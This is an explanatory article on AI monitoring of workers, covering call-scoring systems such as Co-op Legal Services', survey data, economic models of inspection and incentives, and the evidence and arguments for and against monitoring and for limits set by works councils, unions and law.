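# AI monitoring of workers: its effects, the powers of works councils, and AI systems as supervisors

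## What workplace monitoring is and who can limit it

Workplace monitoring is the practice of recording and judging what employees do at work. Supervisors have always done some of it, by walking the floor or listening in on telephone calls. Electronic performance monitoring uses technology to observe, record and analyse how employees work. Examples include time clocks and software that logs how many calls a clerk answers in an hour.

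In AI monitoring, a trained model also evaluates the record, for example by scoring every call for accuracy or politeness. A manager reading a plain log of call lengths has to decide whether eleven minutes was too long, but an AI score already includes a judgment of the call.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's tasks, such as assigning work, rating it, and rewarding or disciplining workers. The software acts on the data recorded about workers. It need not involve AI. For example, a spreadsheet could apply a rule that gives the best shifts to whoever sold most last month. Definitions of the term vary, which affects the statistics. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts even collecting data on workers as algorithmic management, and its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists 15 uses under the headings of instructing, monitoring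 and evaluating. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, treats monitoring separately. Its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) limits algorithmic management to the use of algorithms to coordinate labour.

An AI supervisor is an AI system that gives people instructions, judges their work and recommends or makes decisions about their jobs. Unlike a rostering program, which does one managerial task under prewritten rules, an AI supervisor combines several such tasks and can handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule. The first documented cases date from 2026.

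Computerised monitoring was already controversial in 1986, when a group of computer scientists described it as such, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Advocates expected more accurate assessments and more control over workers, while critics expected stress, faster work and less satisfied staff. A year later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, published *The Electronic Supervisor*, a report on computers that measured how fast and how accurately office staff worked. The practice spread through call centres in the 1990s. Software routed the calls and set the pace, and scholars wrote of operators with "an assembly line in the head", a phrase that Pannini and Benassi (2026) apply to the present in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*. Remote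 work after 2020 gave employers another reason to buy monitoring tools. The consultancy Gartner found that the share of large businesses using them had doubled since the start of the pandemic, though Equitable Growth cautions that private research of this kind does not explain its methods.

### How an AI system scores a call

Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group, advises clients by telephone on wills, probate and estates. In October 2026 a whistleblower told *The Guardian* that the firm was using an OpenAI system to record, analyse and score these calls. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call. It had been running for a couple of months and covered dozens of staff, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026).

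The first step in monitoring is recording, and AI has widened its coverage. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls. A Co-op spokesman told Rose that AI is efficient enough for the firm to review every customer conversation. An employee said that the old checks meant "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes" and that the new ones cover every word.

Systems of this type then turn the sound into text with speech recognition, and a misheard word can directly affect the score. Union representatives whom Pannini and Benassi interviewed in eight British call centres suspected that the software was sensitive to accents and could put neurodivergent staff at a disadvantage. Their evidence was some unexplained drops in scores, and they had no measurements.

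Next the model uses the transcript to answer a question for each criterion on a scorecard, such as whether the clerk confirmed the client's identity or explained the fee. MaxContact's *Call centre quality monitoring*, a vendor's page, describes scores that link back to the exact exchange behind them, so that a reviewer can check one in about 5 minutes instead of the 30 that listening took. The vendor's promise to end reviewer subjectivity is too strong, because somebody still chose the criteria and the model still has to determine what counts as empathy towards a widow. At Co-op the answers add up to a percentage, with pass and fail scores. If 50 criteria counted equally, missing one would lower the score by two percentage points.

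The scores go to managers, typically on a dashboard that ranks staff, shows trends and flags bad calls. The employer, more than the software, determines what happens next. Co-op says it uses the results for support, coaching and development, and that the system does not make decisions. But managers do use the scores to analyse employees' performance, and partly to find ways to raise sales. The firm told Rose it had received no formal complaints or grievances, and it rejected the whistleblower's description of the system as "oppressive and dystopian".

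Other employers tie pay to the scores. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that scores from sentiment analysis, software that rates the mood of a conversation, can change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers in some call centres can ask a manager to review a bad score, but in others a review is hard to get, and many managers have only a limited understanding of how the algorithm works. Across the six countries that the OECD surveyed, 14% of managers said that their firms had tools to sanction poor work, compared with 23% who said that they had tools to reward good work.

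### Other kinds of monitoring

On office computers, software logs keystrokes, mouse clicks and internet use or captures the screen. Employers sometimes collect this data for purposes other than rating workers. Meta used it to help train AI models, and paused the programme in June 2026 after more than 1,600 employees signed a petition in protest. Employers track delivery drivers by satellite, and Amazon tracks many of its warehouse workers through handheld scanners and badge swipes, as Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes. Cameras in lorry cabs check whether the driver is watching the road, and AI-enabled webcams monitor desk workers in a similar way. Wearable devices record movement, and some now pick up brain signals, as noted in a University of Technology Sydney report covered by Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026).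 Headset assistants listen while people serve customers. Burger King's assistant, Patty, can detect words such as "please" and "thank you", and the company was piloting it in 500 US restaurants in 2026. Burger King says that managers will use it for coaching and that it does not score individuals for particular phrases.

A newer kind of monitoring covers what staff do with AI tools. In October 2026 Anthropic added Smart Reports to Claude Enterprise, the version of its AI assistant that it sells to large organisations. According to Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026), the reports are meant to show what work is happening and where. An administrator picks a team and a period of up to 28 days, and Claude reads a sample of the team's sessions. The report covers the work done, its cost and where sessions ran into trouble, as Anthropic's *Get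 started with smart reports* explains. It also identifies sessions that produced nothing useful.

Anthropic leaves the feature off by default, the reports hide names unless the customer switches them on, and personal conversations appear only in totals, according to InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026). If names are switched on, a log records who looked at them. Anthropic also warns customers against using the reports to rate individuals or make personnel decisions, but a customer who switches names on could ignore the warning.

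### How common monitoring is

The main surveys have different results, mostly because their questions and respondents differed. The OECD questioned managers about their firms. The Joint Research Centre questioned workers in every EU country, 70,316 in all according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. Two American surveys, both summarised by Equitable Growth, also covered workers.

| Respondents | Date | Finding | Source |
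|---|---|---|---|
| Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | Published 2025 | Firm has at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers: US 90%; France, Germany, Italy and Spain 79% on average; Japan 40% | OECD |
| Workers in all EU countries | 2024–2025 | Automatic recording of hours 37%; track cards 36%; cameras 14%; schedules set automatically 24% | Joint Research Centre |
| 1,273 US workers | 2024 | At least one form of monitoring 69%; devices 52%; cameras 45%; productivity 37%; location 27% | Equitable Growth |
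| Employees among 18,429 US adults | January–February 2025 | Technology monitors their performance at least "a little" 42%; not sure 17% | American Job Quality Survey, in Equitable Growth |

The 90% figure is the most likely to mislead. A firm counts toward it by using just one of 15 tools, which include software that draws up work schedules, and a manager's tool may cover only some of the staff. The two American worker surveys found similar rates of performance monitoring, 37% and 42%, so about 40% is probably a better guide to the share of US employees who know their performance is monitored. Workers cannot report monitoring they have not been told about, and the Sydney researchers think most Australian workers do not know its true extent.

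None of these surveys measures AI monitoring separately. The closest item is the OECD's question about tools that track the content or tone of calls and emails, which European firms adopt less often than tools that track time or finished tasks. Monitoring is far more common than average in some occupations. About four in five agents in British telecoms and finance call centres work under constant voice recording. In a survey described in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking, and half reported surveillance of their screens.

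### Who can limit an employer

Legal rules, individuals' rights over their own data, and a duty to decide jointly with workers' representatives may each limit an employer's monitoring of its staff. Many workplaces have some mixture of these limits, and some have almost none.

A law binds every employer within its scope, whether or not a worker complains. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) reports that by October 2026 California had passed laws against AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, AI tools that track or predict workers' emotions, and discipline or dismissal by AI with no human oversight. Flat bans suit practices that few people would defend in public, but they are little help with details such as a single question on a long scorecard. Legislators can instead write a general standard. The Sydney researchers want Australian law to require that monitoring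 be "fair and reasonable", with complaints going to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, which would then have to decide what is reasonable case by case.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives data rights to individual workers, who can ask for a copy of the personal data their employer holds and have errors corrected. A call handler might use these rights to get the transcript of a call that got a failing score and show that the software misheard the client. But one worker's request does not change the scorecard for everyone else, usually comes after the score has already harmed the worker, and must go to the company that pays the worker's wages.

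Joint decision-making can take effect earlier, before the employer starts using a system. Its strong form is codetermination, the legal right of workers' representatives to decide certain matters together with the employer. Informing or consulting workers is weaker, because the employer can still go ahead over their objections. Almost two-thirds of the firms in the OECD survey consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic tools, but that figure doesn't show how often the plan changed.

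In Germany and some other countries, works councils hold codetermination rights. All the employees of an establishment, such as a factory or an office, elect its council, whether or not they belong to a union. A union is a voluntary association that usually organises across many employers, bargains over pay and can call a strike. A German works council cannot strike, but it negotiates about the running of one workplace and signs works agreements, which are written contracts that bind the employer and cover the whole workforce. If the council and the employer cannot agree on a matter subject to codetermination, such as technology that can monitor employees, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. Many council members also belong to a union. A union with no members in a call centre has little influence there, but a works council, if the employees have elected one, represents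 everyone who works there.

In the United States, where works councils hardly exist, limits agreed between employers and workers come almost entirely from union contracts. YouGov surveyed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025 for a study published by Equitable Growth. About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. The most common type required employers to give notice of the tools, and the least common gave workers access to the data. More than 40% were unsure what their contract contained, so the true share could well be higher.

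## The case for monitoring workers

Employers' associations oppose many of the limits that legislators have proposed on monitoring. They complain of paperwork and lawsuits, but they also make an economic argument, which explains why employers pay supervisors. Effort is hard to observe, and an employer who never checks may not get it.

### The inspection model

Suppose that a call handler can shirk for a shift, for example by cutting off difficult clients, and that the easier shift is worth g to them. The employer checks a randomly chosen share p of all shifts. A handler whom the employer catches loses L, which might be a bonus. Shirking then brings a certain gain of g and an average loss of p × L, so a handler who cares only about money will work when

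p × L ≥ g.

If the gain from shirking (g) is 20 euros and the loss when caught (L) is 400 euros, the probability of being caught (p) must reach 20/400, or 5%, to deter shirking. At 4% the average loss is 16 euros, so the handler still gains by shirking. Raising p above 5% gets the employer nothing more out of this handler. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) derives a condition of the same form for a whole labour market, where the penalty is dismissal and L is the difference between having the job and being unemployed.

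An employer can also satisfy the condition by raising L instead of p. With a penalty of 40,000 euros, one check in 2,000 shifts would be enough, and the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that rare checks with enormous penalties are the cheapest deterrent. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why firms don't do this. In 1983 about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and firms checked every expense claim when, in theory, spot checks would be enough. The researchers thought the most plausible explanation was that L has a ceiling. Courts refuse to enforce penalties larger than the harm done, and harsh punishment makes even workers who never shirked resentful. With L limited, a firm has to check more often, pay wages that make the job worth keeping, or both.

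How often an employer checks on workers depends on what each check costs. Suppose there are 100 shifts a day and each check takes 15 euros of a supervisor's time. In 98 of the shifts, the worker would gain 20 euros by shirking. In the other two, which the employer cannot identify beforehand, the worker would gain 100 euros, and shirking would cost the employer 120 euros each time. Checking 5% of shifts costs 75 euros a day and deters shirking in the 98. Deterring it in the other two requires checking 25% of shifts, which costs 375 euros. The extra 300 euros would prevent only 240 euros of damage, so the employer stays at 5% and accepts shirking in those two shifts.

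If AI cuts the price of a check to 10 cents, checking 25% of the 100 daily shifts costs 2.50 euros a day. Checking all of them costs 10 euros and deters any temptation up to 400 euros. If there is even a small chance of a temptation above 100 euros, the employer's best choice rises from checking one shift in twenty to checking all of them. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), which models payment for work delegated to AI rather than to employees, includes the limiting case in which inspection is free and the payer loses nothing by inspecting everything.

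Checks also make mistakes, so whether cheap checking helps honest workers depends on how the employer sets L. Suppose the software flags 90% of shirked shifts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. When a shift is checked, shirking adds only 88 percentage points to the risk of a flag, so the condition becomes p × 0.88 × L ≥ g.

| Employer's policy | Share of shifts checked | Penalty | Honest worker wrongly penalised | Average wrongful loss per shift |
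|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few checks, high penalty | 5.7% | €400 | 1 shift in 880 | €0.45 |
| Every shift, penalty cut to match | 100% | €23 | 1 shift in 50 | €0.45 |
| Every shift, old penalty | 100% | €400 | 1 shift in 50 | €8.00 |

Under full coverage with a small penalty, an honest worker loses no more on average from false accusations than under rare checks, and faces small penalties instead of an occasional severe one. That is a real argument for AI monitoring, but the model does not require the employer to reduce the penalty. Dickens and colleagues considered a version in which firms monitor closely to insure workers against false accusations, and doubted that it explained much. Workers in the 1980s objected so strongly to more accurate computer monitoring that members of Congress tried to restrict it.

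Cheap detection also affects wages and jobs. In the model of Shapiro and Stiglitz, firms pay a wage premium so that workers have something to lose if they are dismissed. At a given unemployment rate, doubling the rate of detection halves that premium, and firms then hire more people. This helps people without jobs but can hurt workers who were earning the premium. The same paper shows that, under some conditions, competing firms monitor too much, and a tax on monitoring would make society better off by saving resources spent on supervision. AI weakens this objection to monitoring by making supervision cheap. However, the model leaves out any discomfort that workers feel at being watched.

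### More calls, smaller errors

Employers also argue that monitoring rates workers more fairly. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kelley listed less bias and subjectivity among the benefits of well-designed AI. Birbal (2026), testifying for the CHRO Association, a group of human resources chiefs from nearly 400 large companies, also expected AI to reduce bias and subjectivity in hiring and evaluation, but acknowledged that such benefits "are not automatic".

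The statistical part of the case for monitoring is sound. If an agent handles 80% of calls properly and a supervisor listens to five of them, the standard error, roughly the typical gap between an estimate and the truth, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 5, or about 18 percentage points. For software that scores 400 calls, it is 2 points. About one such agent in four will pass three or fewer of the five calls and so score 60% or lower. If a colleague's true rate is 70% and the supervisor hears five calls from each, the better agent scores higher only half the time. They tie in 27% of comparisons, and the weaker agent scores higher in 23%. With 400 calls each, the better agent scores higher more than 99.9% of the time. Where a bonus depends on the ranking, a sample of five calls leaves much of the result to chance.

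More calls shrink only the random part of the error. Suppose that the software fails one in ten of an agent's good calls because it misinterprets the agent's accent. The agent's measured rate is then 72% instead of 80%, and it will still be about 72% after 4,000 calls. In the first month the software is likely to be closer to the truth than the supervisor, since its error of 8 points is less than the supervisor's standard error of 18. But a supervisor's random errors cancel over time. After five months, 25 calls give a standard error of 8 points, which keeps falling with more calls, while the software's error does not. The software also underrates the same group of people every month, and its narrow margin of error makes the result look reliable.

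Human supervisors can also be biased against an accent, and listening to more calls will not correct this. An employer is more likely to find the bias in software, because it can have people score a few hundred of the same calls without seeing the software's scores, then compare the gap for different groups of speakers. *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace* (Walton, 2026), evidence to Congress from a lawyer who advises employers, reports that some companies run regular bias audits and that one scrapped a hiring system after finding that it favoured men. Correcting individual scores also helps. In British call centres, Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to the tools where managers could fix mistakes and workers could challenge a score, though this is evidence of how workers feel and provides little evidence of how accurate the scores are.

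### Safety, theft and legal duties

The damage from a worker's lapse can far exceed what the worker gained from it. Dickens and colleagues cite the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant in the United States, which closed because its managers could not stop staff sleeping in the control room. Replacement power cost the owners about $14 million a month. The paper also collects estimates of employee theft in the United States, which ranged from $15 billion to $56 billion a year. Such a wide range suggests that nobody knew the true figure, but even the lowest estimate is large.

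Employers today talk more about accidents. According to Walton, cameras with image recognition can spot a worker at height who isn't wearing a harness and raise an alarm at once. The average injury that keeps someone off work costs more than $80,000, so a system may pay for itself by preventing a few a year. Most of the CHRO Association's member companies report tracking employees' movement or location for safety, Birbal told Congress, and firms that run vehicles monitor speed and acceleration. Automated monitoring also helps hospitals keep track of controlled drugs. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank that defends workplace data collection, notes that a union was among those who told the US government that employers use digital surveillance to prevent or reduce illness.

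Opponents of AB 1331, a 2025 California bill, gave the fullest list of such uses. The bill would have made employers disable surveillance tools while workers were off duty, including during breaks. In *AB 1331 (Elhawary) Workplace Surveillance*, a letter on behalf of about 50 organisations, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that state heat rules require employers to watch workers during cool-down breaks, and that employers cannot switch off ransomware defences whenever a worker takes lunch. CSLEA, a union of state law enforcement staff, argued in *Opposition to AB 1331* (2025) that shop cameras deter crime and protect employees. The bill is now defunct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1331 (Workplace Surveillance 2025)* (2025).

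These are good arguments against a carelessly worded ban. They support AI scoring much less strongly, because most of the examples are cameras, key cards and network security, and a camera over a loading dock can work without scoring each employee. Safety justifies scoring individuals mainly where their own conduct is the hazard, as with a lorry driver who is falling asleep.

Some employers also monitor because regulators expect them to supervise their staff. Large banks use AI to search traders' emails and chats for signs of insider trading, and anti-bribery systems search expense records for phrases such as "facilitation fee", as Walton describes. Co-op Legal Services told Rose that its call scoring helps it meet its obligations to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. That does not mean the regulator requires a score for every call.

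### Coaching and evidence for the worker

A larger sample of calls also helps supervisors coach agents. Suppose a client disputes a fee in one call in twenty. A supervisor who listens to five calls has a 23% chance of hearing even one such dispute, while software that processes 400 will find about 20, enough to see whether the agent has a habit worth correcting. Co-op says it uses its call scores for coaching, among other things, and the firm told Rose that a recent staff survey contained no negative mention of the system.

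Employers can also use the data to relieve pressure on workers. Nebraska Medicine, an American hospital group, adopted software that combines scheduling, attendance and personnel records and prompts a manager to speak to a nurse after, for example, several hard shifts in a row. Walton reports that turnover among first-year nurses fell by nearly half within eight months. The comparison is with the same period a year earlier and has no control group, so other changes may account for part of the fall. The example is still useful because the software scored the workload and left the conversation to the manager.

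Monitoring records can also protect workers. Birbal and the California Chamber of Commerce both mention vehicle data or footage that can help defend a driver after a road accident. Walton adds that AI can detect unpaid work by comparing work hours, breaks and after-hours messages, which would help staff whose employer is breaking wage law. The employer holds the evidence in each case, and it has an interest in defending a driver whom another motorist falsely blames. A clerk claiming unpaid overtime is in dispute with the employer, and so benefits only if the employer acts on the record or has to hand it over.

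### What the associations ask for

In Europe, the main employers' bodies oppose new legislation more than they defend any particular kind of monitoring. The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that may cover algorithmic management. In its January response to the Commission's consultation, BusinessEurope (2026), the confederation of national employers' federations, said that data protection law, the EU's AI Act and existing labour law already suffice, and that AI can reduce health and safety risks and raise productivity. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, also opposed new labour law in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which urged the European Parliament to reject a report calling for legislation. In the United States, the Michigan Chamber's *Michigan lawmakers propose strict limits on how employers can use AI* (2026) warned of the administrative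 and legal burden of a state bill on AI monitoring.

Some of the figures in these documents are about AI at work in general rather than monitoring. BusinessEurope cites a survey in which 62% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, but the question covered every use of the technology, including tools that people choose for themselves. Walton cites an average performance gain of 66% from AI, but that figure comes from studies of people who used AI to answer customers, write documents or program, not people monitored by AI.

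Few of these employers ask to monitor without limits. Walton wants monitoring to be legitimate in purpose, open and proportionate, and warns that companies that do not involve their staff will lose good people. The German employers' federation BDA says in *AI at work* (2026) that software has handled shift scheduling and quality control for decades and that new rules would disrupt this. It would rather have employers and unions settle the details in collective agreements, which it wants to take precedence over further EU law. A company that has signed no such agreement would then be subject only to existing law.

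## The case against monitoring workers

Critics of monitoring say that real workers, unlike the call handler in the inspection model, care about more than money and make more choices than whether to work or shirk. Most jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others, and people who feel that their employer distrusts or hurries them may work worse, fall ill or leave. Some critics also have objections that would hold even if monitoring raised output.

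### Tasks that nobody measures

Many firms pay a fixed wage even where they could measure output well and staff would respond strongly to a bonus. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains this with a model in which a worker divides attention between several tasks. Suppose a minute spent on either of two tasks is equally tiring, and the employer pays a bonus for only one of them. The worker then gains by moving every minute to that task, however small the bonus. On a fixed wage, the worker gains nothing by neglecting either task and may as well divide the day as the employer wishes. The argument assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is not the case in the inspection model.

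Suppose a call agent talks to customers for 400 minutes a day. A thorough call lasts 8 minutes and solves the customer's problem nine times in ten. A hurried call lasts 5 minutes and solves it half the time. The employer measures call length and pays 50 cents for each completed call, which rewards short calls.

| | Thorough calls | Hurried calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | 50 | 80 |
| Problems solved | 45 | 40 |
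| Customers still with a problem | 5 | 40 |
| Agent's bonus | €25 | €40 |

When the agent hurries, the employer pays 15 euros more and sees 60% more calls on its dashboard. But the agent solves five fewer problems and leaves 40 customers unhappy, many of whom will call again.

Employers could respond by measuring the second task as well, which AI scoring lets them do cheaply. If the employer also pays more than 3 euros for each solved problem, thorough calls become the better choice, because five more solved problems then outweigh the 15 euros. This depends on an accurate score. Software that works from a transcript will miss the customer who thanks the agent, hangs up and later finds that the advice was wrong. If it counts one in seven unsolved calls as solved, the thorough agent and the hurried one both get credit for about 46 problems a day, so no bonus for solved problems can make up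 the 15 euros. Counting customers who ring back within a week is a better measure and largely avoids this difficulty. Holmstrom and Milgrom also applied their model to job design. An employer could give simple billing queries to agents paid by the call and disputes to agents on a salary.

Other work leaves no trace that an employer could count. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) gives mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions as examples, though the paper is conceptual and has no data of its own. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a worker who trained colleagues in an Amazon warehouse describes one such case. Amazon's system measures the time between barcode scans, so a person who is teaching appears to be doing nothing and has to enter a code by hand to explain the gap. Field studies also support the multitask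 argument. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reviews these studies and reports that workers improved on the part of the job that their employer monitored and did worse on other parts.

### Control as a sign of distrust

Many people do more than their contract requires, and critics think monitoring can make them stop. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a two-player game. The agent has 120 points and decides how many to pass to the principal, who stands for the employer and receives two points for each one passed. Beforehand, the principal can leave the agent free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game. A purely selfish agent would pass nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose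 the minimum.

Most agents passed fewer points when the principal controlled them by setting a minimum. With a minimum of 5, the average fell from about 25 points to 12, and with a minimum of 10 it fell from 23 to 17.5. With a minimum of 20, the average was about 25, close to the 27 passed without control, because the rule forced the least generous agents to give more. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a signal of distrust.

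Later experiments found the same reaction but a smaller loss. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran the two milder versions four more times with 476 people. Agents again held back under control, but usually not by enough to cancel what the principal gained from the minimum. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, records the outcome as "mixed". The same subjects also answered a questionnaire about how motivated they would feel in imagined workplaces, and their answers were much like those in the original study. When another 228 people played for a flat fee, so that their choices cost them nothing, the hidden costs outweighed the gains. People seem to resent control more readily when acting on the resentment is free, which is a reason to give less weight to surveys that ask workers how they would react to monitoring.

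Agents in these games only picked a number, whereas Dorner and Fellner-Röhling gave 244 people, nearly all students, a dull but real task, dragging sliders to the middle of a line for five rounds of 90 seconds. In some pairs the principal decided whether the agent had to reach a minimum to get any pay. In others an algorithm decided, in fact at random. Agents controlled by a human placed more sliders than those a human left free, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Control by the algorithm made no difference to output. The gap between these two effects was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that people respond differently to control by software than to control by a human. Although control did not lower output, agents who had been under control were less likely to entrust the principal with any points in a second game, whether the control had come from the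 human or the algorithm.

The strongest evidence for the distrust argument from an actual workplace comes from a German bakery chain. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, asked workers and managers what each in-store checklist was worth and how much time it took. The firm then removed two of the lowest-rated lists in a randomly chosen half of its shops. Sales rose, far fewer shop managers left, and measurable workplace problems did not increase. The gains came with more trust and commitment among staff, and occurred only in shops where regional managers had predicted them. The time saved does not seem to explain them. Afterwards the chain abolished a checklist that staff found demeaning but kept another that helps coordinate production. Since the firm removed lists that staff rated among the worst, the experiment is poor evidence about monitoring that they consider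 useful.

Defenders of monitoring can build on that difference. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's review includes an experiment in which the hidden costs vanished when agents saw the control as legitimate. A nurse counting controlled drugs at the end of a shift can see that the count protects patients and that everyone has to do it. Universal AI scoring might likewise offend less than spot checks because it singles nobody out. But an employer that checks everyone can no longer show trust by leaving a good worker alone. According to the same review, the most motivated workers reduce their effort the most under control, and employers have the least reason to check them.

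### Strain and lost freedom

Robert Karasek, an American researcher on work and health, proposed in 1979 that the strain of a job depends on how much it demands and how much control the worker has over how to do it. Demanding jobs produce the most strain when workers have little control, but with plenty of control they can be stimulating, and people learn in them. Monitoring can worsen a job in both respects, because a visible target raises the pace and a record of every step leaves workers less room to choose their own method or slow down after a difficult hour.

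Amazon's warehouses come close to Karasek's worst case. Cheon and Erickson spent two years following three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 sites in 12 American states. Forum members said a new picker, who fetches items from the shelves, was expected to pick just over 200 items an hour, or about one every 18 seconds. In peak season the standard was 420. Breaks count as working time in the hourly rate, so at 200 an hour a 15-minute break leaves 50 items to make up. A screen at the workstation shows the current rate all day. One worker said that 99.6% of the target still counted as underperformance unless the manager accepted an excuse. Conveyor belt breakdowns also lowered workers' figures. Workers had to explain any gap of more than three to five minutes between scans to a manager.

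The researchers recruited all 16 interviewees from forums where people complain and ask for advice about the targets, and most were in their twenties. The interviews are good evidence of how working under the system can feel, but not of how many warehouse workers feel that way.

Employers can reply that a nine-second target does the harm, and that a manager with a stopwatch could set the same one. Karasek's model partly supports them, since being observed is not one of its causes of strain. An employer that checks results once a week and leaves the method to the worker takes away little control. Nebraska Medicine used its records to find nurses who needed relief. Researchers also disagree about whether control reduces the strain of high demands or whether low control and high demands each add strain separately. Still, continuous measurement lets employers enforce the target for every worker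 at every moment, which they never could with a stopwatch, and pooled studies find more stress among monitored workers.

A related theory is reactance. The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in 1966 that people who lose a freedom they thought they had will try to win it back. A monitored worker might do exactly what the system counts and nothing more, or look for ways around it. The theory doesn't depend on distrust, so control by a neutral computer should provoke people too. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling expected computer control to lower output for this reason, but it did not. In another experiment they review, agents worked harder when the principal waived control than when a neutral third party did. If only the loss of freedom mattered, it should make no difference who waived control.

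Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's online sessions lasted about 40 minutes, so they could not show whether monitoring would make people leave a job. *Money or Monitoring* (2025) reports a field experiment that randomly varied signing bonuses and the intensity of monitoring for new hires at a Chinese car manufacturer. Closer monitoring improved managers' ratings of the workers' performance, but it also led more of them to quit. Bonuses led people to work longer hours and made them less likely to quit. Reactance may explain the departures, but so could strain or distrust. A firm that trains its staff for months could lose more from the extra departures than it gains in output.

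In Brehm's theory, people do not miss a freedom they never expected to have, so employers that describe the monitoring before a person accepts the job should meet less resistance than those that add it later or leave staff to discover it. Some of the Amazon workers learned how the company measured their work only by asking colleagues or searching online.

### Privacy, dignity and power

In 1983 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on a planned census, derived from the constitution a right to informational self-determination, which lets people decide in principle when and how others use their personal data. The court reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them will avoid standing out, and that no data are trivial once computers can combine them. Although a single gap between a worker's scans reveals little, a year of gaps shows how often the worker goes to the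 toilet, and perhaps that the worker is ill or pregnant.

Konjen uses Michel Foucault's account of the Panopticon to describe a similar effect. Inmates in this prison design never know whether a guard is watching, so they behave as if one always is. Staff whose employer scores every call know they are being monitored each time.

Defenders of monitoring usually answer that work is not private life, because the employer pays for the time, the customer hears the call anyway, and the worker agreed to the contract. The constitutional court also allowed limits on the right where a clear law and an overriding public interest justified them. The argument is good for the content of a service call but much weaker for breaks, health or emotions. People who need a wage cannot refuse their employer's terms as freely as they can refuse a shop's loyalty card.

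Dignity is harder to define, but the warehouse workers described its absence as being treated as a number. Amazon itself asked staff in a regular survey whether their manager treated them more like a number than a person. Two interviewees who had helped managers run a shift admitted that they had started to treat people this way themselves. One said of working with the figures, "It's like an abstraction of who the person is." The other would forget to say hello on busy days when sending somebody to pick for ten hours. On this view, judging people by a score wrongs them because their reasons go unheard, even if the judgment is correct.

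Human bosses also humiliate people and play favourites, and a worker whom the manager dislikes may prefer to be judged by numbers. But Amazon's staff still depended on their managers' favour when a system monitored them. When the system recorded idle time by mistake, a manager decided whether to believe the worker's explanation. Some interviewees said a good relationship with managers helped to keep their records accurate. One, whom the system had wrongly logged as on break for an hour, thought colleagues on worse terms with management could get into trouble over such an error. Interviewees also said managers edited the records to improve their own figures.

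In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so a firm has one too. Such a government is private when the people in charge do not have to answer to those they govern, who have no standing to know the rules, to be heard or to object. In Anderson's view, most American workplaces fit this description, and some employers extend their authority to what workers do off duty. Monitoring adds to that authority because it lets the employer know far more about workers than they know about the employer. This objection would hold even if the scores were accurate and the staff contented, because the employer could still change the rules without asking anyone.

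The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same book that workers can leave, and that firms compete for staff partly by offering them freedom and decent treatment. If people hate a form of monitoring, an employer that uses it has to pay more or lose them, as the Chinese manufacturer did. Anderson answers that a right to emigrate does not turn a dictatorship into a democracy. Leaving also only helps if other employers behave differently, and Cheon and Erickson note that many e-commerce and logistics companies take pride in copying Amazon's methods.

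## The case for limits set jointly with workers, and for limits set by law

Some people accept that employers need to check work but don't think employers alone should decide how far the checking goes. Many trade unionists, and some economists, want employers and workers' representatives to set the limits together. Others prefer laws that cover every workplace. Most people in this middle ground want some of both but disagree about how much to leave to each.

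### Promises that workers cannot rely on

Suppose an insurance company tells its 100 call handlers that software will score their calls for training only, and the managers mean it. A handler who realises that they gave a client the wrong deadline then has a reason to admit it, because a coach will help and the firm can ring the client back. A year later business is bad and the company has to dismiss ten handlers. The scores give it a ranking of all 100, which costs nothing to use and looks fairer than asking managers whom they like. The company has already benefited from the handlers' openness, so keeping its promise would now only stop it from using the ranking.

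The handlers can foresee this from the start. Economists call it a commitment problem, because the employer would gain by binding itself today but will want to break its promise later. Suppose coaching is worth 10 euros to a handler who reports a mistake, and the report would cost them 400 euros on average if the company later used it against them. Reporting is worthwhile only if the handler puts the chance of a broken promise below 10/400, or 2.5%, so someone who is 95% sure the company will keep its promise still stays quiet. Software that scores every call will catch some of these mistakes anyway, but it cannot show the coach why the handler made them.

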